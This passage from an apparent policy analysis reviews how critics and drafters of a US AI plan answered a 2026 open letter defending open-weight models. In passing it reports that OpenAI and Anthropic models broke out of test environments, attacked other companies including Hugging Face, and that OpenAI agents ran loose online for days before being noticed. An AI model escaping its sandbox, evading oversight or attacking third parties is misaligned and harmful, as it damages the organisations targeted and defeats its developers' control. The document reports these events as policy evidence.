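Fortune (2026) also noted a political difficulty. China's leader, Xi Jinping, was making a similar case for openness and against restrictions, so the American companies were defending their country's leadership with an argument its main rival also used.

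### How two of the 2025 reviewers replied

In July 2025 the Center for AI Safety warned about dangerous releases but reassured readers that the plan did not go that far. In its 2026 reply to the letter, the center again warned about misuse but offered no such reassurance. It answered the argument that open models also help defenders by saying that the balance "generally favors attackers".

As evidence, it gave the example of a deadly pathogen that could kill many people before scientists, even with AI's help, developed a vaccine. This example supports the Institute for Progress's earlier warning about biotechnology, but not a general claim that also covers software.

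The centre's basic position changed less than its emphasis. It did not ask for a ban in either year, and it fairly reported that the signatories did not want every model to be open. Some of the difference arose because the centre was judging five specific federal actions in 2025 and answering a general argument for open weights in 2026.

The same issue of the newsletter led with the news that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies. Both sides could cite these incidents. The signatories had warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet for several days before the company noticed. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model, which no developer can do once a model's weights are public. The centre used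 the incidents to argue for slower AI development and did not connect them to open weights.

Mowshowitz sounded much more hostile than he had in 2025, when he approved of three of the five actions. He dismissed the letter as platitudes that companies could sign without giving anything up, and titled the next part of his newsletter "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He had already made the underlying argument in his 2025 review.

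He did revise one judgement in the other direction, admitting that models had become more capable than he expected without open release becoming seriously dangerous. But he thought the danger was now near, and predicted that open models would probably match Anthropic's Mythos within a year. He expected society to respond partly by repairing software in time and partly by accepting the damage.

His view of public support also depends on what the money buys. In 2025 he approved of giving researchers computing power through the NAIRR. A year later he was angry that Lutnick's talks might lead to billions in public money for American open models, which he thought would make everyone less safe. The two views are consistent, because a grant of computing time to a university is very different from a subsidy for a frontier model that anyone can download. But they show how much his approval in 2025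 depended on the plan's small scale.

Mowshowitz also answered people who defend open models as a protection against concentrated power. He argued that if dangerous models circulate freely, a government that survives the consequences will watch its citizens much more closely, leaving them less free than if a few models had been kept closed. This is a forecast about how governments would behave, and he offered no case in which it had happened. But it gives a reason to doubt the assumption, which the companies relied on, that more open models must mean less central control.

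Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, called the letter a protest against an agenda "that mostly doesn't exist". He was right that the letter's critics were not demanding a general ban on open models, but he understated what the White House was considering for Chinese ones.

### Anthropic and the plan's own drafters

Accounts of Anthropic's position conflict. The Wilson Center called the company an "ardent opponent" of open-source AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with release only after the developer had dealt with the cyber, biological and alignment risks. If no developer can build safeguards that survive a model's publication, this rule would keep the most dangerous models closed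 without mentioning open weights. The companies that signed the letter therefore had reason to worry about the proposal, even though it is not a ban.

None of the AI-safety groups that commented on the plan in July 2025 signed the letter. Their absence is weak evidence of their views, since nearly all the signatories are companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" and urged the government to act, but its quoted statement was about runaway models and did not address open weights, nor did its 2025 comments. Mozilla, an original signatory, had already supported openness. OpenAI's signature is more notable because it sells access to closed models, but it had already published its open-weight gpt-oss models.

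Dean Ball helped write the plan as an adviser at OSTP. In posts that Mowshowitz quoted, Ball compared the summer's quarrel to the one over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required large developers to guard against catastrophic harm. He wrote that many of the dangers the bill's opponents had called speculative were now "manifestly happening in the real world", and he thought it was obviously wrong to consider the open letter a bigger event than the Hugging Face attack. Closed models carried out the attack he cited as evidence, and he did not withdraw the plan's support for open ones.
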